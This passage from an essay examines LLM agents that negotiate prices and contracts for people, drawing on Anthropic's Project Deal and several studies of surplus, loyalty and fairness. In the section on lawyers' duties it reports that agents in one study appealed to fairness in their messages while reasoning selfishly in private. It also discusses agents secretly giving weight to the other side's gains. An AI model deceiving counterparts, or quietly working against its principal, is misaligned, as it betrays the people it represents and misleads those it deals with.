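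Higher prices also don't prove that the stronger agents made the division less equal. If the lamp were worth $25 to the buyer, a price of $12 would give the seller a gain of $7 and the buyer a gain of $13, and a stronger agent for the seller would bring those gains closer together by raising the price. To judge the division, we need to know what the item is worth to each side as well as its price.

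Giving everyone a better agent would hardly change prices. If the two estimates can be added, switching sellers from Haiku to Opus raises the price by $2.68 and switching buyers lowers it by $2.45, a net increase of 23 cents. Each person has a reason to pay for the stronger model, but if everyone does, their price advantages almost cancel out and the developer still collects the fees.

### Nine models negotiate supply contracts

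*When LLM Agents Negotiate* measured the surplus as well as the price. In 9,840 negotiations between agents, a seller who could make a product for $30 a unit bargained with a shop that would resell it for $60. They had to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and only the shop knew whether demand was high or low. The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

When each model bargained with a copy of itself, 98.9% of negotiations ended in agreement, and the agents captured 95.4% of the possible surplus before delay costs. They took about three rounds, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical solution. Counting the delay costs specified in the prompts, they captured only 66.2% of the surplus. The researchers treat the lower figure as a stress test, because a round between two agents takes only seconds.

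The study also paired the stronger GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini. These pairs always agreed, and they captured about as much of the surplus as matched pairs did. But the buyer's share of the surplus rose from 35.2% when GPT-5.2 was selling to 52.3% when it was buying, and the seller's average earnings fell from $931 to $680. A developer who monitored only total surplus would have seen almost no difference between the two cases.

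Ability didn't always decide who got more of the surplus. The buyer got 91% when Alibaba's strongest model, Qwen3-Max, bargained with itself, but 38% when GPT-5.2 did. Qwen3-Max is highly capable, yet it kept only 27% as a seller against the other companies' best models.

The seller's agent mattered more than the buyer's in an experiment on consumer goods. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had nine models haggle over electronics, vehicles and property. When the seller used GPT-3.5, the weakest model, different buyer models' discounts varied by only 2.6 percentage points. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, its discount varied by up to 14.9 points depending on the seller's model. This may be because only the seller knew the wholesale price.

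### Patience as an instruction

In the supply-chain study, the prompts gave both agents each side's discount factor per round, a measure of its patience. These factors influenced the division more than the model's capability, the level of demand or who made the first offer. The buyer got 71% of the surplus when its factor was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, and 40% when the factors were swapped. The theoretical solution gives the buyer about 91% in the first case and 13% in the second, so the agents' divisions were closer to an even split than the theoretical ones.

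These four factors together explained only 15% of the variation in the buyer's share, and patience accounted for 90% of that 15%. So most of the differences between deals had other causes, including which company made the model.

In Rubinstein's account, a patient party gets more because it actually loses less by waiting. An agent's patience is a number in its prompt, which a firm can set high even when it is in a hurry. Someone who thinks real bargaining power should affect the division has no reason to give one side a larger share because of a number that either side could have typed. If both sides instruct their agents to be patient, neither gains an advantage and the talks may take longer.

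The evidence on other instructions is mixed. In Anthropic's market, sellers who asked for an aggressive agent got about $6 more per item, almost entirely because they had named higher asking prices in their interviews. Buyers who asked for one didn't pay less. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel in which employees traded books, reran every market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected the outcomes more than the instructions did.

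Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) kept the model the same and had people write their own prompts for agents that negotiated for them. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* reports that the outcomes varied more than when people negotiated with each other. Claude interviewed Anthropic's participants instead of having them write prompts, which may have reduced the effect of differences in their skill at instructing an agent. If people normally write their own prompts, giving everyone the same model won't make their outcomes equal.

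### Terms other than price

The 95.4% figure doesn't mean that agents have generally learned to find the best deal. *From Chats to Markets* had them negotiate more terms, such as delivery times, return policies and lease length, without knowing the other side's preferences. They still often reached agreement, but the average deal captured only 57% to 67% of the possible surplus, depending on the model, and few deals were both efficient and balanced.

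Training on the sum could help recover the lost surplus. If fast delivery is worth $6 to a buyer and costs the seller $2, including it raises the sum by $4 at any price. The agents would learn to include fast delivery, but not who should pay for it. A developer could therefore use the sum to choose the non-price terms and a different rule to set the price, provided the parties can adjust the price.

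The benchmark scores a deal by the product of the two gains, each measured as a share of the largest possible surplus. An even split of 87% of that surplus scores about the same as a 75–25 split of all of it. A developer who trained agents on this score would accept some lost surplus in exchange for a more equal division, whereas the sum of the gains would always favour the larger total.

### Whom the agent should serve

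All of this assumes that a developer may train an agent to care about the other side's gains. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* argues that agents should act "scrupulously in their principals' interest", and that people who authorise an agent are only exercising a right they already have. The paper is about websites that block agents, but the argument extends to bargaining. A tenant may haggle for the lowest rent, so they may also send an agent to do it. If that agent secretly gives weight to the landlord's gains, the tenant has good reason to feel betrayed.

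Project Deal strengthens this complaint. If people can't tell a good result from a bad one, they are unlikely to notice an agent that concedes $2.50 per deal for the sake of fairness. Principals therefore can't rely on their own vigilance to stop a developer from giving them a disloyal agent.

Those who do notice can switch to a tougher agent. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect the demand for agents to depend on their quality and on how users weigh better decisions against saved effort. Someone selling a lamp may keep a convenient agent that gets a slightly lower price. A supermarket with thousands of contracts can compare average prices and will probably switch. The fair agents would then mostly represent customers like the bakery and negotiate against tough agents. A developer who trains only its own agents to be fair could move money from weaker parties to stronger ones.

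Human advocates also have duties to people other than their clients. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to make false statements of material fact to the other side, although by convention a lawyer may bluff about the lowest settlement a client would accept. These rules restrict how a lawyer negotiates, but they do not limit how much the client can gain. A lawyer who wanted to concede money because the other side deserved it would need the client's permission. The comparison therefore supports training agents not to deceive much more than it supports training them towards an even split. Deception is a real concern because *When LLM Agents Negotiate* found agents that appealed to fairness in their messages while reasoning selfishly in private.

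A moderate agent can serve its principal better than an aggressive one if it loses fewer deals. An agent that always closes at an even split earns about as much as one that takes 65% of the surplus but fails 23% of the time. Zhu and colleagues found something like this trade-off with OpenAI's o3, which got the best prices overall but, as a seller, closed fewer deals than average at every budget level. In the supply-chain study, though, GPT-5.2 took nearly two thirds of the surplus from GPT-5-mini without losing a deal. A principal has little selfish reason to want a fair agent when the other side nearly always accepts.

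Perfectly loyal agents can still leave every principal worse off. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) describes two self-driving cars that can each take a motorway or a seafront road. The motorway is worth 6 to a passenger and the seafront 2, but if both cars take the same road, congestion reduces that value by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the seafront. If the cars fully share their passengers' preferences, each does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and each passenger gets 3.

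If one car took the seafront instead, the passengers would get 6 and 2. Sourbut and colleagues measure success by the average payoff, so they count this as the best outcome, even though one passenger is worse off. But if the cars tossed a coin for the motorway, each passenger would get 4 on average. A loyal agent would accept a binding agreement to toss the coin, because its own passenger gains. In this case the agents don't need to be less loyal if they have a way to make commitments.

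If a rule binds all agents, no one has to worry about tougher rivals. People who buy about as often as they sell would lose little from even splits, as would a firm that has the upper hand in half its contracts. A landlord who never rents from anyone can't expect gains as a tenant to offset the losses, and may reasonably object. The rule then needs a justification other than the landlord's own interest, as a minimum wage or a rent cap does.

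A developer whose agents represent both sides can't serve all its users by making every agent tougher, because what one user gains on the price another loses. As a group, users benefit only from more deals, better terms and lower costs. But if the developer sells its stronger model at a premium, it profits when one group of its customers outbargains another. Sharp and colleagues expect competition to make basic agents widely available while premium tiers keep an advantage in the most valuable uses.

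Loyalty and fairness don't always conflict, because some principals want a fair deal. One of Anthropic's participants asked for an agent that colleagues would consider nice and "not a haggler". An agent that pressed those colleagues for another $3 would have been disloyal to that participant. A developer can ask principals how much weight to give the other side and require the agent to follow their answer. This respects loyalty, but each party's share then depends on how generous the other party is.

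### Remedies for unequal agents

Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", the proposal that justice requires every citizen to have access to a good enough agent, even if others have better agents or more of them. A government could run such an agent itself or subsidise private ones. The researchers warn that relying on a single provider could weaken competition and lock people in.

A guaranteed minimum would prevent the worst mistakes. When the models in the supply-chain study bargained with copies of themselves, the weakest tier accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, and the strongest tier in none. Agents in Zhu and colleagues' experiment also sometimes exceeded a buyer's budget or sold below cost. Simple software that checks each contract before the agent signs could catch many of these errors, even without a better model. A minimum does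 less about prices, since Haiku users already had agents that could trade and lost money because other people had better ones.

Matching agents of similar ability addresses that gap directly, but it doesn't guarantee anything close to an even split. Two copies of Qwen3-Max gave the buyer 91% of the surplus, although Zhu and colleagues treat a negotiation between two copies of a strong model as the fair baseline. Matching also doesn't remove differences in outside options and instructions. If a marketplace matched agents by giving the stronger side a worse model, both sides might lose some of the surplus.

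A marketplace could instead run each negotiation twice, swapping the models between the two sides, and set the final terms halfway between the two results. With GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, the buyer would get about 44% of the surplus on average, instead of 35% or 52% depending on who had the better model. Each principal would have to show both models their private instructions, and whoever paid for the better model would lose its advantage.

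Disclosure is easier, but its effect depends on what is disclosed and to whom. The name of a model means little to most people. Learning that sellers with the basic agent get $2.68 less per item would help them more. Sharp and colleagues suggest tracking the performance gap between free and premium agents. Even with that information, people who can't afford the better agent can do little except refuse to trade. Telling the other side could make matters worse, because a strong agent can bargain harder if it is told that it faces a weak one.

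A buyer may also lose money by telling its agent how much it can spend. Zhu and colleagues report that agents with large budgets gave in sooner, although they were instructed to get the lowest price, while agents with small budgets obtained bigger discounts on the same products. Part of this difference arises because a buyer with little money can only complete cheap deals. But a cautious buyer might still understate its budget, at the risk of missing a worthwhile purchase.

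A neutral mediator would avoid the conflict over loyalty. The two principals, or their agents, would report their preferences to one system that represents neither of them and proposes a deal. It could look for trades that both sides miss when they hide what they want, and neither side would gain from having a better negotiator. The mediator would still need good information about each side's preferences. In Project Swap, after a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books matched its owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic attributes most of that market's shortcomings to what the agents didn't know about the participants, rather than to how they traded.

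People would also have a reason to lie to the mediator. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each privately know what an item is worth to them, and it is uncertain whether they should trade, no voluntary procedure can achieve every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. For example, if each person's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, the best procedure completes a sale only when the buyer values the item at least $25 more than the seller does, which captures about 84% of the possible gains. The same limit applies when agents haggle directly, so it isn't a reason to prefer haggling to mediation.

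The parties would have to trust whoever runs the mediator, which is difficult if a marketplace earns its fees mainly from sellers. They would also have to accept its rule for dividing the gain, preferably before they know which side it favours. Even if the mediator had both true valuations of the lamp, $5 for its owner and $19 for the buyer, it would still have to choose a price between them, and every such price gives the same total gain, $14.
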